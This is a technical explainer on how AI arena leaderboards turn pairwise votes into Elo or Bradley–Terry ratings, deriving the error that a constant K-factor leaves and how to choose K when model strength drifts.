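# Noise in Elo-style arena ratings of AI models, and the choice of K-factor

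## How votes between two AI models become a rating

An AI arena is a website that ranks AI models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The largest arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. On November 22, 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

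The site uses these votes to compute a numerical rating for each model. The top ratings are close together. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, the runner-up had 1,520, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. Whether a 7-point lead is meaningful depends on how much error the ratings contain, which depends partly on how the site computes them from the votes.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor can send both models follow-up prompts before voting. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but under the rules in Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count toward the ranking.

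The voter can prefer either answer, declare a tie, or mark both answers as bad. A win gives a model a score of 1, a loss 0 and a tie one half. The "both bad" votes have no obvious score. Chatbot Arena's own notebook code, reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), counted them as ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) excluded them from its reanalysis of Arena's public data.

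If the same two models meet again, with a different prompt or a voter with other tastes, the vote may well go the other way. A rating system assumes that each pair of models has some probability of either result, and it estimates that probability from many battles rather than explaining any single vote.

### From a rating gap to a win rate

Arenas took their formula from chess, for which Arpad Elo developed his rating system in the 1960s. The probability depends on one thing only, the gap between the two ratings. If the gap is model A's rating minus model B's, then for model A

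expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The expected score runs from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). It is the probability that A wins plus half the probability of a tie. Each additional 400 points of rating gap multiplies the higher-rated model's odds by ten.

| Gap in points | Expected score of the higher-rated model | Odds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
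| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the runner-up by 7 points, which gives it an expected score of 51.0% in battles between the two. Its expected score against the fifteenth-place model is only 54.9%.

The same formula is tidier with e in place of 10, as 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/s)), where s = 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points. When two models are closely matched, a one-point change in the rating gap changes the expected score by roughly 1/(4s), or about 0.14 percentage points.

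The formula uses only the difference between two models' ratings, so adding 500 points to every model changes no prediction. The general level of the ratings is therefore a convention. Chatbot Arena started its models at 1000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a paper on ranking models with AI judges, uses 1500 as its base and notes that "only differences are meaningful". Ratings from different arenas cannot be subtracted from one another, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns, because each arena has its own contestants and its own zero point. The research group LMSYS published its first ratings table in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). A small open model, vicuna-13b, ranked first with 1169 points, which measured only its standing among nine models of early 2023. In November 2026, a model listed as Vicuna 13B ranked 393rd.

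### Online Elo and the K-factor

Given the ratings, the formula predicts votes. A rating system has to go the other way, from votes to ratings. Online Elo does this battle by battle. After each vote, both models get a new rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

The K-factor, K, scales the rating change after each vote. If two models have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5. With K = 4, the winner gains 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 points and the loser drops 2. With K = 32, the winner gains 16 and the loser drops 16, so a single vote opens a 32-point gap, which is almost the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026.

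In online Elo, surprising results move the ratings further than expected ones. If one model is 100 points ahead and K is 32, it gains 11.5 points for a win and drops 20.5 for a loss. If 100 points is the correct gap, the favorite wins 64% of the time, and its gains and losses cancel on average, since 0.64 × 11.5 and 0.36 × 20.5 are both about 7.4. If the gap were too small, the favorite would gain on average, and the gap would widen toward the correct value.

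It does not stay there, though, because the next vote moves the ratings again, even if they were exactly right. In a post on an online version of its own score, Arena called this both a drawback, because the score "never converges", and a benefit, because it can adapt when conditions change.

The order of the battles also affects the ratings. If two models start with equal ratings at K = 32 and each beats the other once, the winner of the later battle ends up about 3 points ahead. Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but it is harder to justify for an AI model whose weights no longer change.

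### The Bradley–Terry model

There is a way to get from votes to ratings without any K. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that bears their names in 1952, and Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, traces the idea back to work by Zermelo in the 1920s. Each model has a strength, which is a positive number, and A beats B with probability

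strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The Bradley–Terry model and Elo use the same expected-score curve. Under Bradley–Terry, an AI model of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Defining a rating as s times the natural logarithm of the strength, plus a constant shared by all models, turns the Bradley–Terry win probability into Elo's expected-score formula. Odds of 3 to 1 then correspond to a gap of about 191 points.

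The Bradley–Terry method treats each AI model's rating as a fixed, unknown number. It finds the set of ratings that makes the results of all the recorded battles, taken together, most probable. If A and B are the only models and A has won 64 of their 100 battles, the fit puts A 100 points ahead, because a 100-point gap gives A an expected score of 0.64. With many models, usually no set of ratings matches the win rate of every pair. The fitted ratings instead make each model's expected scores, added up over all its battles, equal its actual total score. The order of the battles doesn't affect the fit, and a vote from the first day has the same weight as one from yesterday.

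The fit also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 4 to 1. This assumes that the odds multiply, but people's actual preferences may not follow this rule.

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 with online Elo, about 4,700 votes and nine models. Seven months later, LMSYS announced in a second *Chatbot Arena* post (2023) that it was moving to a Bradley–Terry fit to make the ratings more stable. The K-factor therefore no longer affects the published scores, though people still call them Elo scores. The project later became a company, LMArena, which was renamed Arena in January 2026 (Arena, 2026). An older version of LMArena's *FAQ* still described each vote as updating the scores through "the Elo rating system".

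Some other arenas still have to choose K. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an arena-style comparison of models that hold spoken conversations, uses online Elo with K = 4 to limit how far noisy judgments move the ratings.

### Variance, standard error and the 95% interval

If we ran the same arena many times with the same models but new voters and prompts, a model would get a slightly different rating each time. The variance is the average squared distance of those ratings from their mean, measured in squared points.

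Nobody can rerun an arena like that, so statisticians estimate the variance from the one set of votes they have. The square root of that estimate is the standard error, which gives the typical size of the chance error in rating points.

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rating. Across many reruns, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rating, which is the rating the model would get from unlimited battles under the same conditions. The ± figure beside a score on Arena's leaderboard gives such an interval.

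In an example from the documentation of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that computes the site's ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53.

Numbers of this size follow from a rough calculation. If a model fights n independent battles, without ties, against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, its share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. One rating point corresponds to a change of 1/(4s) in that share, so the standard error of the rating is 0.5/√n × 4s = 2s/√n, or about 347/√n points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a model to appear on the leaderboard. By this formula, 1,000 votes give a standard error of 11 points and an interval of about ±22. Halving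 the interval takes four times as many votes.

### Checking the scale of Arena's scores

All of this assumes that a 400-point gap on Arena means odds of 10 to 1. In its post on the online score, Arena wrote only that it multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, without giving the base of the logarithm. Standard fitting software uses natural logarithms. If Arena multiplies those coefficients by 400, a 400-point gap means odds of only 2.7 to 1, or an expected score of 73% instead of the Elo scale's 91%.

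The ambiguity affects published win probabilities. Moondra and colleagues describe the top 50 models on Arena as statistically indistinguishable, partly on the ground that a 50-point gap gives the leader a win probability of 0.53. That figure assumes a natural-logarithm scale. The same paper equates 400 points with odds of about 10 to 1, and on that scale a 50-point gap gives a win probability of 0.57.

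For the older scores, the notebook code that bryanyzhu reprints multiplies the inputs by the natural logarithm of 10 before fitting. This puts the coefficients in base-10 logarithmic units, and multiplying them by 400 gives the usual Elo scale. Arena-Rank has since replaced that code. When LMArena released it, the company listed changes to the weighting of battles, the calculation of intervals and the speed, but none to the scale.

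Judging by the sample output in Arena-Rank's documentation too, Arena's scores must be on the Elo scale, with 400 points to a factor of ten in the odds. By the formula 2s/√n, the small variances of the ten models listed would require about 413,000 appearances between them if s were 400, but about 78,000 if s were 173.7. The example's dataset has roughly 140,000 battles, which makes 280,000 appearances for some fifty models. The larger figure exceeds that total, while the smaller is quite plausible. Ties lower both figures because they make scores less variable, but even if a third of the votes were ties, s = 400 would leave almost no battles for the other forty-odd models.

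An online Elo rating with a constant K keeps moving however many votes come in, so some error never goes away. How large is that error? Arena's fitted ratings have no K, and they come with standard errors of a few points. Are those standard errors large enough, given that real voters, prompts and pairings are less orderly than the formulas assume?

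## Deriving the error that a constant K leaves in a rating

Once the starting value no longer matters, an online Elo rating varies around the true rating with a variance of about sK/2. At K = 4 this is 347 squared points, or a standard deviation of about 19 points. The variance does not depend on the number of votes, so a model with a million battles has the same error as a model with a thousand. The derivation uses one approximation, which works well at the values of K that arenas use.

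### How one battle changes the error

Take a model whose true rating stays fixed, and suppose for now that its opponents' ratings are exactly right. Let e be the error in the model's rating, meaning the current rating minus the true one. Since the true rating doesn't move, a battle changes the error by the same amount as the rating:

new e = e + K × (score − expected score)

Let p be the model's true probability of winning. This derivation ignores ties, which make scores less variable and the error smaller, so the score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The score therefore equals p plus random noise that averages zero. As for any yes-or-no outcome, the variance of this noise is h = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two models are equal and 0.083 when one is a 10-to-1 favorite.

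The expected score in the update comes from the current rating, which is wrong by e. If e is positive, the expected score is too high. The approximation is in how much too high. The expected-score curve is S-shaped, but a short stretch of it is nearly straight, so its tangent can stand in for it. The slope of the tangent is h/s per point, which for equal models is the 1/(4s) of the previous section. The expected score is then about p + (h/s) × e, and the update becomes

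new e ≈ (1 − Kh/s) × e + K × noise

Each battle shrinks the error by a fraction Kh/s on average and adds fresh noise. With K = 4 and equal opponents, that fraction is 0.0058. If the rating is 19 points too high, one battle corrects it by about 0.1 points on average, while the result moves it about 2 points up or down. The correction outweighs the noise over many battles only because it always acts in the same direction.

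### Where gain and loss balance

To get the variance, square both sides and average over many possible histories of the arena. The noise of a new battle averages zero whatever the current error is, so the product of the two terms averages zero as well. Writing V for the average squared error,

new V = (1 − Kh/s)² × V + K²h

The square expands to 1 − 2Kh/s + (Kh/s)². The last term is about 0.00003 at K = 4, small enough to drop. Each battle then removes a fraction 2Kh/s of the variance and adds K²h.

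If V is small, battles add more than they remove and V grows. If V is large, it shrinks. It stops changing when gain and loss are equal:

(2Kh/s) × V = K²h, and so V = sK/2

At K = 4 with equal opponents, the stationary error variance is 347 squared points. At that level, each battle adds 16 × 0.25 = 4 squared points and removes 1.15% of 347, which is also 4.

Errors in the opponents' ratings hardly matter, because the update multiplies each error by Kh/s, and the square of that product is as small as the term already dropped.

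### Why the win probability cancels

The result does not depend on h, so a model that always faces much weaker opponents ends up with the same error as one that always faces equals. A battle against a much weaker opponent gives little information about the model's strength, but it also adds little noise to the rating. When a model is a 10-to-1 favorite, h is a third of its value for equal models, so each battle adds a third as much variance and removes a third as large a fraction of the existing variance. The error settles at the same level but takes three times as many battles to get there.

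The cancellation depends on the logistic curve, whose slope is proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of the result. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that this is the only curve with that property, apart from sideways shifts of it. Elo originally used the cumulative normal curve. With that curve, the stationary variance would be about a fifth lower for a model that is always a 10-to-1 favorite than for one that always faces equals.

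The same balance is familiar from machine learning. An Elo update is one step of stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry model. It takes a single battle and moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the observed result more probable. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied this procedure with a constant step size. They found that it first moves toward the best solution and then "bounces around its vicinity". For a single unknown, their general formula gives

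variance = step size × noise variance / (2 × curvature)

where the curvature measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the best value. If the votes really follow the Bradley–Terry model, the noise variance equals the curvature, which leaves half the step size. On the Elo scale the step size is sK, so the variance is again sK/2.

Applying the formula to all the ratings at once also shows that the errors of different models are nearly uncorrelated in a large arena. The variance of the gap between two ratings is therefore twice the variance of one rating, or sK, and the standard deviation of the gap is √(sK).

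### The size of the error at each K

| K | Standard deviation of one rating | Standard deviation of a gap | Time constant, equal opponents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.3 points | 13 points | 695 battles |
| 4 | 18.6 points | 26 points | 174 battles |
| 16 | 37 points | 53 points | 43 battles |
| 32 | 53 points | 75 points | 22 battles |

The error grows with the square root of K, so halving it takes a K four times smaller.

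These errors are large when the models being ranked are close together. If the 7-point lead at the top of Arena were the true gap and the site still used online Elo with K = 4, the top two models would appear in the wrong order about 40% of the time. With K = 32, the figure would be 46%, close to the 50% expected from ordering them at random.

Szczecinski proposes √(Ks) as a rule of thumb for the smallest rating gap that justifies calling one player better than another. The paper gives this threshold as 90 points for K = 20 and 104 for K = 60, but its own formula, with s = 174, yields 59 and 102. Even at K = 10, about the lowest value used in chess, the formula yields 42 points, while neighbors among the top twenty players in the March 2026 world ratings were less than 20 points apart.

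### How long the starting value matters

A new model usually starts from an arbitrary rating, and each of its own battles multiplies the initial error by 1 − Kh/s. The time constant is s/(Kh) battles, or 4s/K for equal models, where h is one quarter. About 63% of the initial error is gone after one time constant, and 95% after three.

A rating takes more battles to settle when the models are unevenly matched. At K = 4, the time constant is 174 battles against equal opponents and about 525 against opponents 400 points weaker.

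*Elo Ratings and the Sports Model* (Aldous, 2017) reported a simulation study that cast doubt on the common claim in sports that 30 matches are enough for a rating to converge. No single number can be right, because the time constant depends on K. Thirty battles against equals remove 75% of the initial error at K = 32, but only 16% at K = 4. National football teams play few matches, and Szczecinski found that over six years of data the FIFA men's ranking had not converged for the vast majority of them.

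A small K therefore gives a low final error and a long wait for it. Suppose a model enters 100 points away from its true rating and then faces equal opponents. Its typical error (the root of the average squared error) combines what is left of the 100 points with the noise that has built up since:

| K | After 50 battles | After 200 | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 93 points | 75 points | 25 points | 9 points |
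| 4 | 76 points | 36 points | 19 points | 19 points |
| 16 | 47 points | 37 points | 37 points | 37 points |
| 32 | 53 points | 53 points | 53 points | 53 points |

Of these four values, K = 16 is best after 50 battles, K = 4 after 200 or 1,000, and K = 1 after 5,000. *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments* (Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues, 2022) gives an approximate formula for the best constant K after a given number of games. The best K falls as the number of games rises and is higher when the players differ more in strength.

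They also derive an upper limit on K, above which the ratings are less accurate than giving every player the same rating. When the players are close in strength, the limit is approximately twice the variance of the true ratings divided by s. If the true ratings of Arena's top fifteen models were spread evenly over the 34 points between first and fifteenth place, their standard deviation would be between 10 and 11 points, and the limit would be about 1.3. With K = 4, the errors in online Elo ratings would be larger than the real differences between these models, though the ratings could still separate them from much weaker ones.

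### How well the approximation holds

Zanco and colleagues reach the same variance by a more formal route. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, that each game pairs two players at random, and that the true strengths follow a normal distribution. Then they replace the function that Elo minimizes with a quadratic approximation around the true strengths, which amounts to using the tangent of the expected-score curve. For M players, their result on the Elo scale is

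variance = (sK/2) × (M − 1)/M ÷ (1 − cK/s)

The factor (M − 1)/M is there because every point one player gains is a point another player loses, so the errors always add up to the same total. It is close to 1 in a large arena. The number c is the average of h² divided by the average of h, and it is never more than one quarter. The last factor restores the small terms that the short derivation dropped, and at K = 32 it raises the variance by at most 5%.

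They tested the theory on ten regular seasons of SuperLega, the Italian volleyball league, from 2009/10 to 2018/19. Each season had 12 to 15 teams and 132 to 210 games. They ran Elo on the results with three step sizes, equivalent to K of about 17, 151 and 432, and compared the measured squared error with the predicted one as each season went on. The prediction followed the measurements well at all three step sizes.

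This is weaker support for sK/2 than it may seem. Each team played only 22 to 28 games a season, while the theory implies a time constant of roughly 70 games at K = 17. The ratings at that K were still far from settled when the season ended, so the data could test only how the error approached its final value. The error did settle at K = 151, but no arena uses a K close to that. The teams' true strengths are also unknown, so Zanco and colleagues used strengths fitted to the same games that they fed to Elo. The measured error is therefore the distance between two estimates from the same results.

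In a simulation, the true ratings are known. Szczecinski simulated 30 players whose true ratings had a standard deviation of about 123 points, and repeated the simulation 200 times. At K = 60, the simulated variance was 5,807, which is 11% more than the 5,220 predicted by sK/2. For an average K of 20, it was 1,762, about 1% more than the predicted 1,740.

The second comparison is less clean than it looks, because K was not fixed at 20. The simulation drew it at random from 10, 20 and 30 for each match, and Szczecinski put the average into the formula. But the noise that a match adds is proportional to K², so the large steps add more than the small ones save. Repeating the derivation with a varying K gives

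variance = s × (average of K²) / (2 × average of K)

which is about 2,030 in this case. The simulated 1,762 is well below that and close to what a fixed K of 20 would give. It's not clear why. The case of K = 60, where K really was constant, is the better test.

The excess of 11% at K = 60 has two causes. One is the small squared terms that the derivation dropped. The other is the bend in the expected-score curve. The curve is flatter far from its center, so when a rating is badly wrong, the correction is weaker than the tangent implies, and the rating can stray further. For equal models, carrying the algebra one order further multiplies the variance by about

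1 + K/(2s)

with half of the increase from each cause. At K = 60 and with 30 players, this raises the prediction to about 5,900, which is within 2% of the simulated value even though the simulated players were not equal.

The same correction adds 1% to the variance at K = 4 and 9% at K = 32, where it raises the standard deviation from 53 points to 55. The simple formula, sK/2, is accurate enough for the values of K in the table. The discrepancy is noticeable by K = 60, and the formula is no longer a good guide at a K of several hundred.

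One special case has an exact answer. *How Accurate is Your Rating?*, a blog post about online games, assumes K = 16 and opponents whose ratings always equal the player's current rating. Every win then adds 8 points and every loss subtracts 8, so the possible ratings are 8 points apart. In the long run, the player must rise from each rating to the next as often as they fall back. This determines the share of time spent at each rating without a tangent-line approximation.

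The exact average distance from the true rating is 29.8 points, and a normal curve with variance sK/2 gives 29.7. Rearranging the post's formula shows that the exact distribution is an equal mixture of two normal curves, each with variance sK/2, centered 4 points above and 4 points below the true rating. Its total variance is 1,406, close to the single curve's 1,390. The post also gives about 56 points as the limit below which 95% of errors fall, but this must be a slip, since the distribution derived there gives 72.

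### What mathematicians have proved without the approximation

Online Elo is a Markov chain, because the next set of ratings depends only on the current set and the next battle. Aldous proved in 2017 that the chain settles into a stationary distribution, in which the individual ratings keep moving but the probability of finding them in any given range stays the same.

The main tool in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) is a comparison between two copies of an arena that get the same pairings and votes but start from different ratings. Suppose that model A leads model B by 50 points in the first copy and by 10 points in the second. When the two models next battle, A gains less from a win in the first copy than in the second, and drops more from a loss, so the two leads move closer together either way.

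Cortez and Tossounian show that the overall distance between the two sets of ratings never increases and eventually shrinks to zero. Their proof requires K to be below 4s, or about 695 points, which every practical system satisfies. The starting ratings therefore do not matter in the long run, and there is only one stationary distribution. They also prove that the process approaches this distribution exponentially fast, as expected from the time constant.

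Their second main theorem shows that as K goes to zero, the stationary distribution concentrates on the true ratings, and the average absolute error is at most a constant times √K. The linearized formula has the same dependence on K. The theorem is of little use for computing an actual error because its constant is large, so the numerical estimates come from the linearized formula. For equal models at K = 4, the theorem's bound is at least five times the 15 points that sK/2 implies.

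There is also no hard limit on how wrong a rating can be. Cortez and Tossounian prove that the ratings can eventually come arbitrarily close to any arrangement with the same total, including one with the weakest model far in front. But the probability of very large errors falls exponentially with their size. In their two-player simulations with an extreme K, equivalent to 417 on the Elo scale, the distribution of a rating has two separate humps instead of a single bell curve.

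*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves related results for a version of Elo that caps the ratings. The results allow some pairs of players to meet more often than others. Both the variance and the squared bias (the squared distance between the average rating and the true one) are at most proportional to K, with a larger constant when the pairings connect the players poorly. The cap is there for the proof and probably makes little difference in practice. In the paper's simulations without a cap, with up to 1,000 players and true ratings within 174 points of the average, no rating went beyond 304 points in 50,000 battles.

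In the stationary state, a rating changes by zero on average, so a model's average expected score exactly equals its average actual score. The average ratings are still biased, because the expected-score curve is not straight. For two models, expanding the curve shows that the average rating gap is too wide by about K × (p − 0.5), where p is the favorite's win probability. For a favorite that should win 64% of the time, the bias is 4.5 points at K = 32 and 0.6 points at K = 4, which is small compared with the random error.

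Noise distorts predictions more seriously. When two ratings are far apart, part of the gap is usually luck, so the higher-rated model wins less often than the gap implies. In Szczecinski's simulation, the best predictions came from dividing the gaps by 1.13 when K averaged 20 and by 1.45 when K was 60. A displayed gap of 100 points at K = 60 then means an expected score of 60% instead of 64%. These factors depend on the spread of the true ratings and would be larger for players closer in strength.

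### Why more votes do not help

More votes reduce the error only until the influence of the starting value has faded. After that, each new vote adds as much variance as it removes, and old results lose influence as fast as new ones arrive. The rating can converge if K shrinks as the battles accumulate, but it then responds slowly when a model changes.

A constant-K rating can nevertheless look settled, because successive ratings are strongly correlated. The correlation between two ratings n battles apart is about e^(−n/T), where T is the time constant. At K = 4, ratings 100 battles apart still have a correlation of 0.56. If a rating is 20 points too high today, it will probably still be too high tomorrow, unless the model has hundreds of battles in between.

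So a flat line on a chart of recent ratings is poor evidence of accuracy. Suppose someone tracks a K = 4 rating for 174 battles, which is one time constant, and measures its spread around its own average over that period. They will typically get a standard deviation of about 10 points, roughly half the true 18.6, because the measurement misses any error that all the values in the period share. The measured spread approaches 18.6 only when the period covers many time constants.

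Averaging the rating over a long period reduces the noise. Over N battles against equal opponents, with N much larger than the time constant, the average has a variance of about 4s²/N. K cancels out because a larger K makes the individual ratings noisier but also makes them independent of one another sooner. The standard error is 2s/√N, the same as the rough figure in the previous section for a rating estimated from N battles at once. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that such time averages come close to the true ratings with high probability. However long the average runs, the small bias remains unless K is also reduced.

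Some current benchmarks average differently. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which rates AI systems that carry out language-model research, uses Elo with K = 32. It runs Elo through its recorded comparisons in 4,000 random orders, starting each run from 1500, and publishes the average of each system's final ratings. This removes almost all of the error that comes from which comparisons happen to be last. It cannot remove the error in the comparisons themselves, because all 4,000 runs use the same results. Because every run starts from 1500, the published rating of a system with few comparisons also stays too close to 1500. With K = 32 and equal opponents, a system needs about 65 comparisons to remove 95% of that starting error.

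## Choosing K when a model's strength changes

If a model's true rating never changed, the best K in the long run would be the smallest one that let the estimated rating converge in an acceptable time. But the true rating might change, for example because a developer updates the model without renaming it or because the arena attracts different voters. A larger K is useful then because, with a small K, the estimated rating stays near its old value for a long time.

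Random votes add noise to an online Elo rating, and the rating lags behind the model's true strength when that strength changes. Raising K increases the noise but reduces the lag, so the best K depends on how far the true rating moves per battle. The formulas below assume roughly equal opponents, so that each battle corrects a fraction K/(4s) of the error.

### A true rating that wanders

The simplest model of drift is a random walk. After each battle, the true rating changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance q, independent of earlier changes. Over n battles, the total change has variance nq. For example, if a true rating drifts with a standard deviation of 10 points over 10,000 battles, then q = 10²/10,000 = 0.01 squared points per battle.

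The earlier balance of gain and loss needs only one new term. Each battle still removes a fraction K/(2s) of the error variance V and adds K²/4 through the randomness of the vote. The movement of the true rating adds q. V stops changing when

(K/(2s)) × V = K²/4 + q, and so V = sK/2 + 2sq/K

The first term is the noise that a constant K leaves even in a fixed rating, and the second is the cost of lagging behind. One grows with K and the other shrinks with it, so their sum is smallest where they are equal:

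best K = 2√q, with error variance 2s√q

In the example, the best K is 0.2, and the typical error is 5.9 points. At K = 4, the error would be 18.7 points, nearly all of it noise from the votes. K = 4 would be best only if the true rating wandered by about 200 points over 10,000 battles.

Nobody knows q exactly, but a rough guess is good enough. The typical error rises by only 12% if K is twice or half its best value, and by 46% if K is four times too large or too small. Because K depends on the square root of q, a guess for q that is off by a factor of four puts K off by only a factor of two.

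Ties and uneven pairings both raise the best K. If a third of the votes between equal models are ties, the votes are less noisy and the best K is 22% higher. Against opponents 400 points weaker, each battle corrects less of the rating error, and the best K is 1.7 times as high as against equal opponents.

### Steady changes and sudden jumps

Suppose instead that the true rating rises by r points in every battle. The rating falls behind until the average correction per battle, K/(4s) times the lag, equals r. From then on it follows at a constant distance:

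lag = 4sr/K

This is the distance that the true rating travels in one time constant. Adding the square of the lag to the noise gives a mean squared error of

sK/2 + (4sr/K)²

which is lowest at K = 4(sr²)^(1/3). A steady rise of 10 points over 10,000 battles means r = 0.001. The best K is then about 0.22, with a lag of 3.1 points and a typical total error of 5.4. The two kinds of drift are quite different, but they lead to nearly the same K.

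After a sudden jump, the fraction of the error remaining after n battles is e^(−nK/4s). Recovering 90% of the jump takes 1,600/K battles, which is 400 at K = 4 and 8,000 at K = 0.2. Jumps of several hundred points take somewhat longer, because the expected-score curve flattens and the corrections are smaller than the linear approximation implies.

| K | Typical error, random walk | Typical error, steady change | Battles to recover 90% of a jump |
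|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 8.6 points | 14.1 points | 32,000 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 points | 5.4 points | 8,000 |
| 1 | 9.5 points | 9.3 points | 1,600 |
| 4 | 18.7 points | 18.6 points | 400 |
| 32 | 53 points | 53 points | 50 |

The two error columns give long-run values for a change of 10 points per 10,000 battles.

Occasional jumps in random directions have the same average effect as a random walk. A jump of J points every N battles adds J²/N to the variance per battle, and this takes the place of q. For a 50-point jump every 10,000 battles, q is 0.25 and the best K is 1. The typical error is then 13 points over the whole period, but it is 51 points just after a jump and about 9 once the rating has recovered. Someone who mostly cares about spotting a change quickly would want a higher K than the formula gives.

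Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, proves a bound on the error of all the ratings together, without the tangent approximation. The bound has the same two parts, one proportional to the step size and one proportional to the drift divided by the step size, so it is lowest when K is proportional to the square root of the drift. But the bound is not a good way to choose the actual value of K, because its measure of drift includes the absolute size of each move as well as the square, and for small moves the absolute size is much larger. For the random walk above, minimizing the bound would give a K of at least 7 instead of 0.2.

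In a footnote, Zanetti describes a variant of the bound that uses only squared moves. Minimizing this variant makes K proportional to the cube root of the squared move, as in the formula for steady change. This makes sense because the bound has to cover every kind of drift, and a rating falls further behind when small moves all go in the same direction than when they partly cancel.

### Why chess uses a larger K

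In chess, K is typically between 10 and 30, according to *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011). The random-walk formula implies that these values suit a player whose strength wanders by 50 to 150 points over 100 games. That seems a lot for an established grandmaster, but not for an improving teenager.

Chess and AI arenas differ mainly in the number of games. Suppose a chess player's strength and an AI model's strength both wander by 50 points a year. If the player has 100 rated games that year, q is 25 and the best K is 10. If the model has 40,000 battles, q is 0.0625 and the best K is 0.5. The 40,000 figure is realistic, since the 427 models on Arena's list in November 2026 averaged about 43,000 battles each. An arena that copies K = 32 from chess in effect assumes that its models' strengths change by hundreds of points within a few hundred battles.

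Chess organizers also have to correct large rating errors with few results. Chan (2022), in *MSE-optimal K-factor of the Elo rating system for round-robin tournament*, derives the K that minimizes the ratings' mean squared error after a round-robin tournament, in which everyone plays everyone else. The best K depends strongly on the number of players and on how far the ratings are from their true values before the tournament. The exact formula contains the true ratings, which are unknown, so Chan averages over a statistical model of them.

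The tangent approximation gives a simpler version. If D is the average squared error of the ratings before the tournament and there are n players, then

best K ≈ 4s/(n + 4s²/D)

With ten players and typical errors of 100 points, this gives a K of about 31. K drops to 12 if the errors are only 50 points, and to 17 if there are thirty players with 100-point errors. These values are common in chess and make sense when each event adds only a few games and ratings are off by dozens of points. Neither condition holds for an AI model with thousands of votes.

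Other sports may need an even larger K. In the Italian volleyball league that Zanco and colleagues used as a test, the fitted team strengths had standard deviations of roughly 190 to 330 points, and every season began with equal ratings. Their formula for the best constant K, applied to a quarter of a season, gave about 151, and with that value the ratings settled within a season.

### Letting K fall as battles accumulate

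A new model in an arena is in much the same position as a chess player with an unreliable rating. It needs a large K at first and a small one later. The tournament formula provides the schedule if n now stands for the number of battles so far:

K after n battles = 4s/(n + 4s²/D)

For a starting error of about 100 points, K begins at 53, drops to 6.2 by the hundredth battle and reaches 0.7 by the thousandth. If the true rating is fixed, this decreasing K is much better than any of the four constant values compared in the previous section.

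| Typical error | After 50 battles | After 200 | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of K = 1, 4, 16 and 32 | 47 points | 36 points | 19 points | 9 points |
| Falling K | 44 points | 24 points | 11 points | 5 points |

Once n is large, K is close to 4s/n and the error is close to 2s/√n, the same as for a rating estimated from all n battles at once. The falling K in effect gives every vote the same weight, so the rating is very slow to follow a change. After a jump in the model's strength at battle 10,000, the rating takes another 90,000 battles to cover 90% of the jump, compared with 8,000 for a constant K of 0.2.

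The obvious fix is to stop lowering K once it reaches 2√q. A new model's rating then settles quickly, and an established model's rating still follows slow changes in the model's strength. FIDE, the world chess federation, does something similar, using K values from about 10 to 40, with the highest for newcomers.

### Keeping an uncertainty for each model

A schedule based on the number of battles treats all battles as equally informative and ignores long gaps between them. Glicko and related systems instead store a rating and its estimated variance for each player, and use the variance to compute the size of the next rating update.

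The principle comes from the Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. In simplified form, the filter handles each battle in two steps. First it adds q to the variance P, because the true rating may have moved since the last battle. Then it uses the vote, which reduces the variance:

1/new P = 1/P + h/s²

where h is p(1 − p), as before, and is one quarter for equal models. The filter changes the rating by K × (score − expected score), as Elo does, but with K = P/s, using the new P. An uncertain rating therefore moves a lot and a well-established one moves little.

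Without drift, this K follows exactly the falling schedule above. With q = 0.01 and equal opponents, it starts the same way but levels off at 0.2, where P is 34.7 squared points. For a model that has long been in the arena, the filter works the same as online Elo with the best constant K. But it also handles newcomers sensibly, and it handles models that return after a long absence sensibly if the variance grows with time as well as with battles.

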